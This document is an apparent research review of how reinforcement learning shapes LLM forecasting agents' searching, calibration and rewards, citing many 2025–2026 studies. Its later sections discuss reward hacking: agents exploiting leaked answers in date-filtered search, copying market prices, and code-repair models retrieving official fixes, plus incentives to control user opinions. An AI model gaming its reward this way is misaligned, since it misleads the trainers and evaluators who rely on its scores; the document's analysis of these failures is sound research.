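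A reward for accuracy gives an agent reason to look for details that someone making a practical decision could ignore. Oddie's *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (1997) notes that, for a practical decision, a free experiment is strictly worth doing only if some result could change the choice. In Hosiasson's example, a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday and can take pictures only in fine weather. If the photographer would go at any chance of fine weather above 50%, a weather report that can only move the chance from 80% to 70% or 90% is useless. Under a proper scoring rule, however, the best probability to report changes whenever the agent's own probability does, so any evidence that moves it is worth having.

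Good's result depends on conditions that a real forecaster may not meet. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Schwarz calls the general conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof assumes. It assumes that the observation is free and that making it doesn't affect the events that matter. It also assumes that the person updates by the rules of probability and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

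Language models often fail to update correctly. Suppose the agent in the example moves twice as far as it should after reading the early-voting figures, from 0.8 to 1.0 instead of 0.9, or to 0.2 instead of 0.5. Its expected score is then 0.16, the same as if it had never looked. If it overreacts more than that, it scores better by not looking. In the terms of Proposition 1, reading the figures removes the information gap but creates a reporting gap at least as large. The score therefore favors not looking if a model updates badly enough, and training might teach such a model to read less instead of teaching it to update more accurately.

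Models can also have trouble with the amount of text they collect. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, argue that old and repeated search results crowd a model's context and make the evidence harder to combine. They gave an untrained model a tool for condensing its findings into a short summary, after which the software deleted the raw pages. On 126 Polymarket questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.193. Its weights and web tools stayed the same, but the summaries may also have changed what it searched for, so the less crowded context may not account for all of the gain.

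### Access, computing power and time

Proposition 1 assumes that the available evidence is fixed. If an agent gained access to a larger archive, its best achievable score would stay the same or improve. In theory, then, a reward for accuracy favours gaining access to more evidence as well as using the evidence already available.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) provides a way to check for incentives of this kind. It represents a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and one box is the agent's decision. A variable has value of information if observing it before the decision would raise the best achievable score. This is possible only if the variable is still informative about the score given the agent's other observations. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school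 affects the grade. Seeing race could therefore improve the prediction only if the predictor doesn't see the school. Similarly, a forecaster gains nothing from an article that only repeats one it has already read.

Everitt and colleagues also define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has this incentive on a variable if it can change its expected score by changing that variable. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision through the variable to the score. For example, a program that recommends posts to maximize clicks may have an incentive to change users' opinions, because the posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks.

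A predictor without a search tool decides only what probability to report. Evidence it hasn't seen can have value of information, but its report doesn't affect what evidence it gets, so it has no incentive to control that evidence. A search tool can create this incentive by adding the causal path query → evidence → report → score. The theorem covers a single decision, but it applies here if we fix the rule for turning evidence into reports and treat the query as the decision. Similarly, an agent that could open a paid archive would have the path action → access → evidence → report → score. This goes beyond the theorem's original examples, but the same reasoning applies to anything else that improves the forecast.

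Computing power adds no evidence, but it can narrow the reporting gap by letting the agent check its reasoning or run a simulation. Good made the related point that consulting a record is itself an observation, so the theorem also supports using evidence one already has, as long as looking it up uses almost no resources. Waiting adds evidence, because a later archive contains everything in the earlier one and usually more. An agent that could choose when to answer would do best to wait until the event was over, so trainers fix the forecast date to prevent this.

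Everitt and colleagues caution that their diagrams show which incentives are possible, not how strong they are. For the Brier score, the remaining expected loss limits their strength. After reading the poll and the early-voting figures, the agent can gain at most 0.13 on that question from any further access, whereas a system rewarded for making money has no comparable limit.

Better access could also help with thousands of later forecasts, and an agent that cared about its accuracy on all of them might value that access highly. But the training methods described so far reward each forecast separately, so a rollout gets no extra reward for making later ones easier. The theorem is also about the best possible policy, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen only actions the model has tried. If none of the model's tools can extend its access, training never rewards it for doing so.

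### What a cost per search changes

Chai and colleagues prove that an agent can learn when to stop if research has a cost. They divide research into segments, each ending with a summary or the final forecast. If U(k) is the expected utility after k segments and c is the cost of each, the agent's net utility is

J(k) = U(k) − ck, with c > 0

They assume that no segment adds more than the one before it, and that one number of segments, τ*, is better than all others. Each training update multiplies the probability of stopping after k segments by exp(ηJ(k)), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This shrinks the probability of every other stopping point relative to that of τ*. If the sum of the step sizes grows without limit, the probability of stopping at τ* approaches one.

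The rule also applies to the ballot example if we count searches instead of segments. If each search lowers utility by 0.05, the net utilities of zero, one and two searches are −0.25, −0.21 and −0.23. An agent that starts equally likely to make any of these choices will make one search 87% of the time once the step sizes add up to 100, and 98% once they add up to 200.

Without a penalty for searching, the same updates lead the agent to make both searches. If a third search would find nothing new, making it doesn't change the utility, so the updates never change the relative probabilities of making two searches and three. An agent that made the useless search half the time it had the chance would keep doing so indefinitely. The score alone teaches the agent neither to continue nor to stop once the evidence runs out.

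The theorem describes exact updates, and Chai and colleagues say it does not cover the approximations used in practical training. They also use a different reward, in which another language model grades each segment without knowing how the event turned out. This reward has no explicit penalty for further segments, but the grading criteria include whether the agent stops searching when more results would add little. If the trained models learned when to stop, they learned it from these criteria rather than from a reward for accuracy minus a penalty for further segments.

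AlphaBet and the agent that Afifi and colleagues trained have a cap on tool use instead of a penalty for each use. An ideal agent allowed three searches without penalty has no reason to leave one unused if it might help at all. If each search instead reduced its reward by 0.05, it would skip any search with an expected gain of less than that.

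## How did training change the way forecasters do research?

Before training, Afifi and colleagues' model tried to search 3.8 times per rollout on average. Afterwards it tried 2.25 times, leaving at least a quarter of its permitted searches unused. It was also better calibrated and almost always submitted a forecast. The researchers conclude that it learned when not to search as well as how to search, but there are other, more mundane possible explanations for the drop.

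### Fewer searches

The environment accepted only three searches per rollout, so the untrained model's average of 3.8 attempts means that it often attempted more searches after reaching the limit. On average, at least 0.8 attempts per rollout must have failed for this reason. If the trained model never attempted a fourth search, the end of these failed attempts accounts for at least 0.8 of the total fall of 1.55. The number of searches that the software actually ran would then have fallen by at most 0.75, from 3 to 2.25. It may not have fallen at all, because the untrained model could have averaged 3.8 attempts by making one or two in some rollouts and repeated attempts in others until its ten turns ran out.

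Rollouts of the latter kind would also help explain why the untrained model submitted a forecast on only 79% of the test questions. A rollout that ended without a forecast earned a reward of 0.55. Suppose two of the eight rollouts on a training question failed this way and the other six earned 0.75 each. The average reward is 0.70, so the two failures are 0.15 below it. GRPO then makes everything the model wrote in the failed rollouts less likely, including the repeated requests to search. The model learns to search less, even if searching never made a forecast worse.

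The same reward also indirectly discourages searching, because an agent that runs out of turns leaves its forecast missing. On the test questions, the trained agent's forecasts would have earned about 0.75 on average, 0.20 more than a missing forecast. An extra search that improved the expected score by 0.01 was therefore not worthwhile if it raised the chance of running out of turns by more than five percentage points. This risk would have mattered most early in training, when many rollouts still failed.

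Afifi and colleagues report that after a search comes back empty or the filter removes its results, the trained model is less likely to search again and reasons more from the evidence it has left. That would be a sensible response to an environment where many searches fail, and the model may still have read about as much. Rollouts contained about 36,000 tokens of input whichever model produced them, which is consistent with the trained model mostly skipping searches that would have been refused or come back empty, since those add hardly any text. But this is weak evidence, because the token count is a rounded figure from an estimate of running costs.

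Averages over all rollouts can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also released a record of every evaluation rollout, which anyone could use to count the refused, empty and successful searches. A more decisive test would give the same trained agent six searches instead of three, and compare questions that the first search nearly answers with questions that it leaves open. An agent that had learned how much a search helps would search more on the open questions and use some of the extra searches, while one that had only learned to stop in time would search about as often on both kinds of question.

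The DeepSeek V3.1 agent succeeded with ten tool calls after training with as few as three. This suggests that a trained agent can still perform well when its tool-call limit changes, but it provides little evidence about how an agent decides to stop.

### Fewer tool calls after training without tools

Tool use can fall even when training involves no tools. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet's base model, GLM-4.5-Air, with the OpenForecaster method of Chandak and colleagues, in which the model answers from supplied news passages without searching. They then tested the trained model with AlphaBet's tools and limit of 200 calls per forecast. It made an average of 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the base model.

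Neither model came near the limit on average, so learning the limit can't explain the difference. Training also never rewarded or penalized a search. The model had practised on 52,183 questions that it could only answer by reasoning from the text it was given, and it most likely carried some of this habit into a setting where it could have searched for more. A one-third drop in tool use therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about the value of searching.

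Ye and colleagues suggest that this model gained so little from its training because the evidence was thinner. But its poor Brier score on Forecast-Dojo may be partly due to the form of its answers. It named one outcome and stated its confidence, so the researchers had to divide the remaining probability equally among the other options. This makes for a crude forecast, because the test questions had about eight options on average. The outcome the model named was right 42.8% of the time, slightly more often than the untrained model's first choice, at 41.6%.

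### More reasoning, about as much searching

The DeepForecaster models of Chai and colleagues changed in another way. The researchers first trained a 35-billion-parameter model on example rollouts, to teach it when to condense its findings into a summary and how to write one. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using GRPO for one version and an older algorithm, PPO, for the other. These are the averages on questions from the FutureX benchmark:

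| | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries per rollout | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Tool turns per segment | 3.18 | 2.98 | 3.08 |
| Tool turns per rollout (approximate) | 15.0 | 14.8 | 16.1 |
| Tokens of reasoning per rollout | 32,700 | 38,000 | 41,200 |

A rollout has one more segment than it has summaries, because the last segment ends with the forecast. Multiplying the number of segments by the tool turns per segment gives the approximate totals in the third row. Chai and colleagues emphasize that the models make fewer tool calls before each summary, but over a whole rollout, the PPO version used its tools about as much as before, and the GRPO version used them slightly more. Reasoning changed most clearly, growing by 16% with PPO and 26% with GRPO.

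The reward came from a grader that wasn't given the outcome, so these results don't show the effect of rewarding accuracy. The grader gave higher scores for well-targeted searches, justified changes in probability and faithful summaries. A model may score higher on these criteria simply by writing longer explanations.

More tool use didn't consistently mean better forecasts. The GRPO version, which used its tools most, scored 73.5 on one of the two FutureX measures, against 67.7 for the PPO version (higher is better). But the PPO version did better on 126 Polymarket questions, with a Brier score of 0.147 against 0.160 for GRPO (lower is better).

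Each summary includes the model's current probabilities, so the summaries also record how its forecast changes. Brier scores generally improved from the first summary to the last. On a question about Airbnb's share price, for example, the agent changed its forecast after checking whether a reported high fell within the dates the question covered. An untrained model may also improve within a rollout.

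Training has sometimes made research much longer in agents that answer factual questions. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebSeer*, noticed that search agents tend to stop once they have a plausible answer, and designed their training to prevent this. Their model first imitated long, successful rollouts that included checks and corrections. During reinforcement learning, it could submit up to 20 answers to a question, and after each one the software reported how well it matched the correct answer. The trained agent used its tools in much longer chains and correctly answered 90.0% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The task may explain part of the contrast with forecasters. Some page usually contains the answer to a factual question, and an agent that stops one step short of it gets little or no reward, whereas a forecaster that stops early only has a rougher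 probability. Nobody can tell a forecaster during a rollout that its answer is wrong. But He and colleagues also criticize earlier question-answering agents trained by reinforcement learning for using short chains, so the task alone evidently doesn't make research longer. The choice of examples and the repeated feedback probably matter more.

### The Iran forecast, step by step

Counts of tool calls don't show whether an agent chooses its next step well. Afifi and colleagues print in full their trained agent's attempt at the Iran question. The agent wrote down a probability with each tool call, before it saw the result:

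| Probability | Next action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Search: "Donald Trump Iran diplomatic policy nuclear deal" | Mostly history of the 2018 withdrawal |
| 0.12 | Open a Wikipedia article on the withdrawal | Blocked by the filter |
| 0.10 | Search: "Trump 2024 campaign Iran policy foreign position" | One article, from August 2024 |
| 0.10 | Open that article | Blocked by the filter |
| 0.08 | Search: "Trump Iran sanctions nuclear negotiations 2024" | Al Jazeera article of 21 April 2026 |
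| 0.75 | Open the Al Jazeera article | Summary describing uncertain talks in Islamabad |
| 0.20 | Submit the forecast | Question resolved No |

The early steps are poor research. The forecast date was 11 June 2026, yet the agent twice searched for material from 2024, and just before its last search its notes still listed the result of the 2024 election as uncertain. It also lowered its estimate twice without a reason, from 0.12 to 0.10 after the filter blocked the Wikipedia page and from 0.10 to 0.08 after it blocked the article from August 2024. A page the agent couldn't read should not have changed its estimate. By the time it reached 0.08, it had also raised its stated confidence from low to medium, although it had found nothing about the current state of relations.

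In its last search, the agent asked for 2024 again but happened to get an article from April 2026. It did better from this point. It noticed that the article was recent, predated the forecast date, and contradicted everything in its notes. The excerpt broke off mid-sentence, so the agent opened the page. This was a good choice because no other source in view was as likely to change its estimate.

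The jump to 0.75 was too large, because two governments can negotiate without the president attending a meeting in person. The agent corrected it by going back to the question's rules. It considered a range of 0.15 to 0.25 and submitted 0.2, the midpoint.

Claude Opus 4.5's searches on the same question were better targeted but less successful. Its first query included 2025 and 2026 and returned nothing. Its second found a report of indirect talks in Oman in February 2026, at which the Iranian foreign minister had not met the American envoys face to face. Opus then tried to open a Wikipedia page, which the filter blocked, and its third search also returned nothing. It submitted a probability of 0.35 and got a Brier score of 0.12, compared with the trained agent's 0.04.

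These rollouts show how an agent revises a forecast, but not what training changed, because Afifi and colleagues don't print the untrained model's attempt. The trained agent also used all three of its searches here, so it didn't show the restraint that the averages suggest. The model wrote the probabilities because its instructions required them, and they may not match whatever determines its final answer.

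### Did training lead to better evidence?

The best evidence that training improved an agent's research is the experiment in which Ye and colleagues had several models forecast from the articles found before and after AlphaBet's training. For each question and forecast date, they used four collections of each kind. They removed the search queries, the reasoning and the forecasts, so that a reader couldn't copy an agent's conclusions. Every combination of reader and type of collection produced 12,752 forecasts. The average Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, were:

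| Reader | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Within each reader's row, better articles make a difference of 0.011 to 0.016. Better judgment of the same evidence makes a larger difference, about 0.06 between the untrained model and AlphaBet in the same column.

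The gain from better articles was modest compared with the gain from having any articles at all. GPT-5.6 Terra's score improved by 0.102 with the articles found before training and by 0.113 with those found after. By this measure, training made the agent's research about a tenth more valuable to GPT-5.6 Terra and about a sixth more valuable to the untrained reader.

AlphaBet also beat the untrained model by 0.035 when neither had anything to read, so more than half of the improvement in judgment didn't depend on evidence. The model may have learned better starting odds, such as how rarely dramatic events happen before a deadline. The total improvement of 0.074 is roughly 0.035 from better forecasts without evidence, 0.025 from better use of the same articles and 0.014 from finding better articles.

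The experiment measures how useful the articles were, so it doesn't show whether AlphaBet searched more, opened more pages or wrote better queries. It also leaves out anything the agents worked out with their Python tool. The gains from better articles are statistically significant for all four readers, but the tests account only for the choice of questions, not for how much the result would vary if the researchers trained the model again.

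Research may be able to contribute more. Liptay and colleagues compared four off-the-shelf models on 1,417 questions. The models either did their own research, typically with 10 to 20 tool calls, or worked from the same research summaries, prepared in advance. When they did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the four, with a score of 0.131 on the ordinary Brier scale, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.143. When they all used the summaries, Gemini was the best at 0.141 and Opus scored 0.153, so Opus's earlier advantage evidently came from the information it found.

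Opus scored 0.022 better with its own research than with the prepared summaries. AlphaBet's gain of 0.014 from better articles would be only about 0.007 on the same scale, because the scale that Ye and colleagues use doubles the score of a yes-or-no forecast. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and a summary may lose details that an article contains. But it suggests that research skill can vary between agents by considerably more than AlphaBet's training changed it.

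A system that researches well can still fail to use what it finds. Liptay and colleagues examined forecasts of whether a Nigerian university union would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The union's president had promised that the next phase of its action would be total, but had also said that the union would meet again before deciding on an indefinite strike. Opus noted this qualification but left it out of its final analysis and gave a probability of 72%. A more accurate system that Liptay and colleagues had built gave 30%, and no such strike took place.

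That system's explanations included more discussion of how the forecast could be wrong than Opus's did. Such discussion was among the three most prominent features in 38% of its explanations and in under 10% of Opus's.

### Calibration and overconfidence

In experiments by Afifi and colleagues, training improved calibration more clearly than the overall Brier score. Calibration error fell by about a third, from 0.185 to 0.128. Hiding the market price worsened the models' Brier scores by 0.04 to 0.075, which they describe as several times the effect of any training they measured. That implies training improved the Brier score by perhaps 0.02 at most.

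Even this comparison is imperfect, because the researchers calculated calibration error only from submitted forecasts, so the figure before training leaves out the fifth of questions that the model didn't answer. Small samples also inflate the measure. With 265 forecasts divided into ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the market's Brier score would show an error of about 0.07 by chance. The improvement is still convincing because it recurs in other versions of the experiment. For example, the error fell from 0.099 to 0.065 when market prices were visible, and it also fell when search was switched off.

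Reinforcement learning can also make a forecaster overconfident, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. This depends partly on whether GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, as the usual version does. The division changes only the step size for a single group, but over many questions it changes which forecasts training favours.

Suppose that the evidence supports a probability of 0.8, and that half of the model's rollouts report 0.7 and the other half 0.9. If the event happens, the bolder forecast earns 0.08 more than the cautious one (0.99 against 0.91). If it doesn't, the bolder forecast earns 0.32 less (0.19 against 0.51). The event happens four times in five, so the frequent small gains and the rare large losses cancel exactly:

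0.8 × 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.32 = 0

Without division by the standard deviation, training correctly favours neither forecast on average, because both are equally far from the true probability of 0.8. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.04 when the event happens and 0.16 when it doesn't, so dividing by it makes the bolder forecast's gain and loss the same size. The bolder forecast gets the higher reward four times in five, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence.

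Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this for questions with any number of outcomes. For a large group of rollouts with the same evidence, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as replacing the true probability q(k) of each outcome k with

q̃(k) ∝ q(k) / (σₖ + ε)

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome k occurs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The results are then rescaled to sum to one. In the example, 0.8/0.04 is 20 and 0.2/0.16 is 1.25, so the model's reports move towards 20/21.25, or 0.94, instead of 0.8. With other patterns of reports, the same distortion can make forecasts too cautious.

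The division had a large effect in practice. With the log score as the reward, GLM-4.5-Air reached a Brier score of 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, on the 0-to-2 scale. The untrained model had scored 0.731, so training with the usual version of GRPO, which includes the division, made its forecasts worse. A Brier reward produced a gap of similar size. The outcome the model rated most likely was right about equally often with and without the division, so the division mainly changed the model's stated confidence.

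This kind of overconfidence is hard to notice from single outcomes. In a simulation of 250 outcomes that Mantic published with Thinking Machines Lab, an overconfident forecast scored better than a calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast scored much better on average. AlphaBet's training therefore subtracts the group average but omits the division, as does the OpenForecaster method.

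## Does the reward pay only for good forecasting?

The Brier score is only part of the reward for most of these systems. Trainers add terms to keep rollouts orderly or to reduce noise, and the training algorithm can distort the score's effect. Even without distortion, the score rewards an accurate forecast however the system reached it, including by finding the answer on a web page.

Some of the additions leave accurate forecasting as the best policy, and others don't:

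| Addition | Used in | Is accurate forecasting still the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for malformed answers and nonexistent tools | AlphaBet | Yes |
| Low fixed reward for a missing forecast | *Do Your Own Research* | Yes, if the agent can always finish in time |
| Compulsory first search | FutureWorld | Yes |
| Bonus for naming the right outcome | OpenForecaster | Yes |
| Score against other models' forecasts | Mantic's agent | Only if those forecasts match the evidence |
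| Grades from a model that doesn't know the outcome | DeepForecaster | Only if the grades track expected accuracy |

### Additions that do no harm at the optimum

AlphaBet loses up to 1 point for a malformed answer and up to 0.5 for calling tools that don't exist. Ye and colleagues prove that these penalties don't change the best achievable score. Penalties can only lower the reward, so no policy can score higher than the best forecaster would without them. If one of the best forecasters also avoids both penalties, it keeps its full score, and any policy that matches that score must forecast just as well.

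The proof doesn't cover the agent's behavior before it reaches the optimum. The tool penalty is half the fraction of calls that name a nonexistent tool, so one bad call out of two carries a penalty of 0.25, and one out of ten carries a penalty of 0.05. An agent that has made a bad call can therefore recover some reward by making valid calls it doesn't need. This incentive disappears once the agent stops calling nonexistent tools.

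Afifi and colleagues' reward of 0.55 for a missing forecast is also harmless to an agent that can always finish, since any honest forecast earns more on average. But when they evaluate a model, they treat a missing forecast as a forecast of 0.5, which is equivalent to a reward of 0.75. Training therefore gave the model a stronger incentive to finish than the reported score would have.

In FutureWorld, Han and colleagues require the model to search at least once in each rollout. This doesn't worsen an ideal forecaster's predictions, since it can ignore a useless result. But because the first search is required, it isn't evidence that the model has learned a habit of searching.

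OpenForecaster gives an extra point for naming the right outcome. In the version that Ye and colleagues reproduced, an answer with stated confidence u earns 2 − (1 − u)² if it is right and −u² if it is wrong. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is highest at u = q, where it is q + q². This rises with q, so the model maximizes its expected reward by naming the most likely answer and stating its true confidence. Without the extra point, the maximum would be q², which also rises with q, so the same policy would still be best.

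### Rewards that favour agreement or good style

Mantic's reward does change the best forecast. In its November post with Thinking Machines Lab, Mantic describes mixing two log scores to reduce noise. One is the usual score on the actual outcome. The other is the score the agent would get on average if a reference forecast, made by a group of frontier models, were correct. Suppose the first has weight λ, the agent's evidence supports q, the reference forecast is m and the agent reports p. On a yes-or-no question, the expected reward is

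λ[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)] + (1 − λ)[m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p)]

This is the expected log score for an event with probability λq + (1 − λ)m, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting that probability. With λ = 0.5, q = 0.8 and m = 0.6, it should report 0.7. If the agent has found evidence that the frontier models missed, it lowers its expected reward by giving that evidence full weight. Because the agent can't see m, it also gains by learning to guess the other models' forecasts.

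Accepting some bias to reduce noise can still be worthwhile. Early in training, the reference is probably closer to the truth than the agent is, and a small bias may do less harm than the noise of single outcomes. The bias matters more as the agent approaches the accuracy of the models it is compared with.

DeepForecaster's grader, a language model called GLM-5.2, never sees the outcome. Chai and colleagues have it mark each segment of research in five areas: search, evidence, inference, probability, and the accuracy of the running summary. Each area has three criteria, marked 0, 1 or 2. The reward is

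- U, the average mark rescaled to run from 0 to 1, if the segment has no serious violation
- −1 if it does, for example because the model fabricated a fact, gave an invalid probability or used a leaked outcome

Han and colleagues say that UniPat AI's forecasting system, Echo, also trains on rubric grades instead of actual outcomes. They object that this leaves a gap between the training signal and the aim of predicting well.

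Chai and colleagues prove that replacing outcomes with calibrated grades leaves the expected update unchanged and makes it less noisy. In their setting, grades are calibrated if each segment's grade equals the average final reward that follows from it. Nothing in the rubric guarantees this, so the policy with the highest reward is the one GLM-5.2 grades best, even if another forecasts better. For example, two rollouts might cite the same evidence but report 0.7 and 0.8, and the grader might find both numbers defensible. If the evidence supports 0.8, the second would have a Brier score 0.01 better on average, but the two would get the same grade under the rubric.

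The researchers examined 150 rollouts on 30 live questions to justify ignoring outcomes. Predictions were right about as often in rollouts with reasoning or research errors as in rollouts without them, so outcomes are a poor way to detect such errors. This also suggests that correcting the errors would do little for accuracy, though 30 questions are too few to be sure.

Accuracy did improve. On 229 ForecastBench questions, reinforcement learning with PPO reduced the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151, and GRPO reduced it to 0.176. On the Polymarket questions, where the model had scored 0.162 before reinforcement learning, the improvement was smaller with PPO and negligible with GRPO. The qualities a grader rewards in research evidently overlap with those that make forecasts accurate, at least for a model at this level. It is unknown whether they would still overlap after much longer training.

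### How dividing by the standard deviation leads to certainty

In the earlier example, the event had a probability of 0.8, but dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as the usual version of GRPO does, moved the target to 0.94. That was the target for only one step. The standard deviations depend on the model's current reports, so the target moves again as those reports change.

Suppose the model's reports cluster closely around some value r. With a Brier reward, the standard deviation is then proportional to 1 − r if the event happens and to r if it doesn't. Putting these into Ye and colleagues' formula, and ignoring the small constant ε, gives a simple rule for the odds of the distorted target q̃:

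q̃/(1 − q̃) = q/(1 − q) × r/(1 − r)

If q is 0.8 and the reports start near 0.5, the target is 0.8, which is the correct forecast. When the reports reach 0.8, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 and the target is 0.94. When they reach 0.94, the target rises to 0.985, and then to 0.996. The reports can settle only at 1. For any event with a probability below one half, they move toward 0 instead. The log score leads to the same equation.

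Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already observed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of Yes answers, and trained a minimal model that could report any whole percentage from 1 to 99. The reward was the log score. With standard GRPO, the model ended up reporting 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category with a rate below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed the division.

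They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from real gene-editing experiments. The model estimated the probability that altering a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with division by the standard deviation and 0.036 without it. The share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% was almost the same, at 67% with the division and 68% without it, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. PPO and a third algorithm, RLOO, which also don't divide by the standard deviation, produced well-calibrated models too.

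The evidence from forecasting agents is consistent with this, but part of it needs a correction. When Ye and colleagues trained with a Brier reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). But the model trained with the division also produced 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the other model, and each of these was scored as a 2. Leaving out the unusable forecasts reduces the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04, and this remaining gap comes from the probabilities themselves. With a log reward, both methods produced few unusable forecasts (10 and 13), so nearly all of the 0.092 gap reflects worse probabilities.

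In these experiments, a division in the update rule causes the forecaster to answer 99% to everything. This might look like gambling for a high score, but the minimal model in the simulation could hardly have a strategy, since it has just one adjustable number for each combination of category and answer.

### Floors, wrong labels and lucky bets

The log score creates a smaller distortion. A forecast of zero for an event that happens would score minus infinity, so programmers usually set a floor on the probability. Ye and colleagues use 0.001 in their runs with a log reward, which makes the worst score about −6.9. They prove that this floor makes the score improper.

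Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2%. An honest report has an expected score of −0.0144, while a report of zero has an expected score of −0.0138, because the floor limits the loss if the event happens. Reporting zero scores better on average for any probability up to about 0.27%. The gain is tiny, but it teaches the model to call unlikely events impossible. The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no floor.

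Errors in the recorded outcomes have the opposite effect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% when software settles generated questions by searching the web. If 3% of outcomes are wrong at random, an event with a true probability of 1% will be recorded as a Yes about 4% of the time. The forecast that earns the most reward is then 4%, so the agent learns to predict the recorded outcomes, including the errors.

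Choosing a winner among forecasters also gives them an incentive to gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of questions about American politics in 2025, asked before the 2024 election. Suppose the election is a toss-up, and each event has a 90% chance if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 for everything and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster that assumes the first candidate will win reports 0.9 for everything, and scores 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 if not. Its average of 0.41 is much worse, but it ranks first half the time. A human contest winner has admitted to answering this way. Paleka and colleagues say it remains unclear whether language models do, since their answers to related questions aren't very consistent.

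The gamble could also affect training. GRPO averages over many questions, but if they all come from the same few months, they share one election result. A model can then improve its reward by learning how that period turned out. AlphaBet improved on questions it answered without any articles, and part of that improvement might come from learning the outcomes of its training events. Training on questions in date order, as Turtel and colleagues did, prevents later events from revealing the outcomes of earlier ones. Paleka and colleagues object that this still trains the model mainly for short horizons, because the model has already learned from the events just before each question.

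### Leaked answers

A forecaster can score well in a way its trainers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the environment leaves a loophole. The usual remedy for a loophole is to change the environment, and most forecasting teams deal with leaks this way.

Forecasting systems have a large incentive to find leaked answers. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter was worse, at 81% and 55%. A model that forecast from Google's results had a better Brier score with pages that leaked strongly (0.10) than with pages that had no leaks (0.24).

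That difference of 0.14 is about seven times the largest improvement in Brier score that training could have produced for Afifi and colleagues. If an environment leaked answers this badly, rollouts that happened to find the answer would earn the highest rewards in their groups, and GRPO would reinforce the queries that led to it. Better research would raise the reward far less.

Old pages leak later information in ways that a program has trouble spotting. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to the months before the announcement. The search returned a page supposedly published in January 2024 that highlighted the prize. The audit found the same problem with updated pages and with links to newer stories beside an old article. Something missing from a page can also be a clue.

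The choice of questions can also reveal answers, because some questions can resolve early in only one way. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for the same reason. On questions generated from news articles, even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy by using patterns in how the questions were written.

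Models trained on software tasks do exploit leaked answers. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models being trained to repair code retrieved the official fix from a project's version history or copied a finished implementation from another folder.

Comparable cases from forecasting are hard to find. Paleka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that forecasters could have gamed their evaluations through such shortcuts, but had no proof that this had inflated the published results. The closest to direct evidence is Chandak and colleagues' finding that training on questions containing their own answers made a model worse at forecasting. Trainers now remove most leaks before training starts, so cases may be scarce because models have few chances to exploit leaks.

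An agent's reward can favour a shortcut that its instructions forbid. AlphaBet's prompt tells the model never to forecast from memory of how the event turned out, but the outcome score doesn't penalize this. DeepForecaster's rubric does penalize using a leaked outcome, with a score of −1. This is an advantage of grading the process, provided the grader can recognize a leak in the text.

### Market prices and other people's forecasts

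Copying the market is a shortcut that also works on live questions. When Afifi and colleagues made market prices available, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's score of 0.189. The frontier models depended on the prices more than the Qwen model, whose score worsened by only about 0.04 without them, both before and after its training.

If the agent could have looked up market prices during training, doing so would have earned far more reward than better searching did. It would also have made most searches useless, because a price already reflects much of the public evidence. FutureWorld allows this kind of training because it leaves market sites open, and an agent trained this way might well do less research than an untrained model.

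Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd. This makes sense as a benchmark, since copying the market price would score zero, but it would change nothing as a training reward. The market's score on a question is the same for every rollout in a group, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. A rollout that copied the price would still outscore one that did mediocre research by the same margin. To train independent research, a team has to hide the price, as Afifi and colleagues did.

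Hiding the price doesn't hide every published forecast. A blocklist can exclude prediction-market sites, but a newspaper article that quotes the odds, or an analyst's prediction, may still get through. Some forecasts are also in the model's training text. For example, traders on the site Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explained their reasoning publicly.

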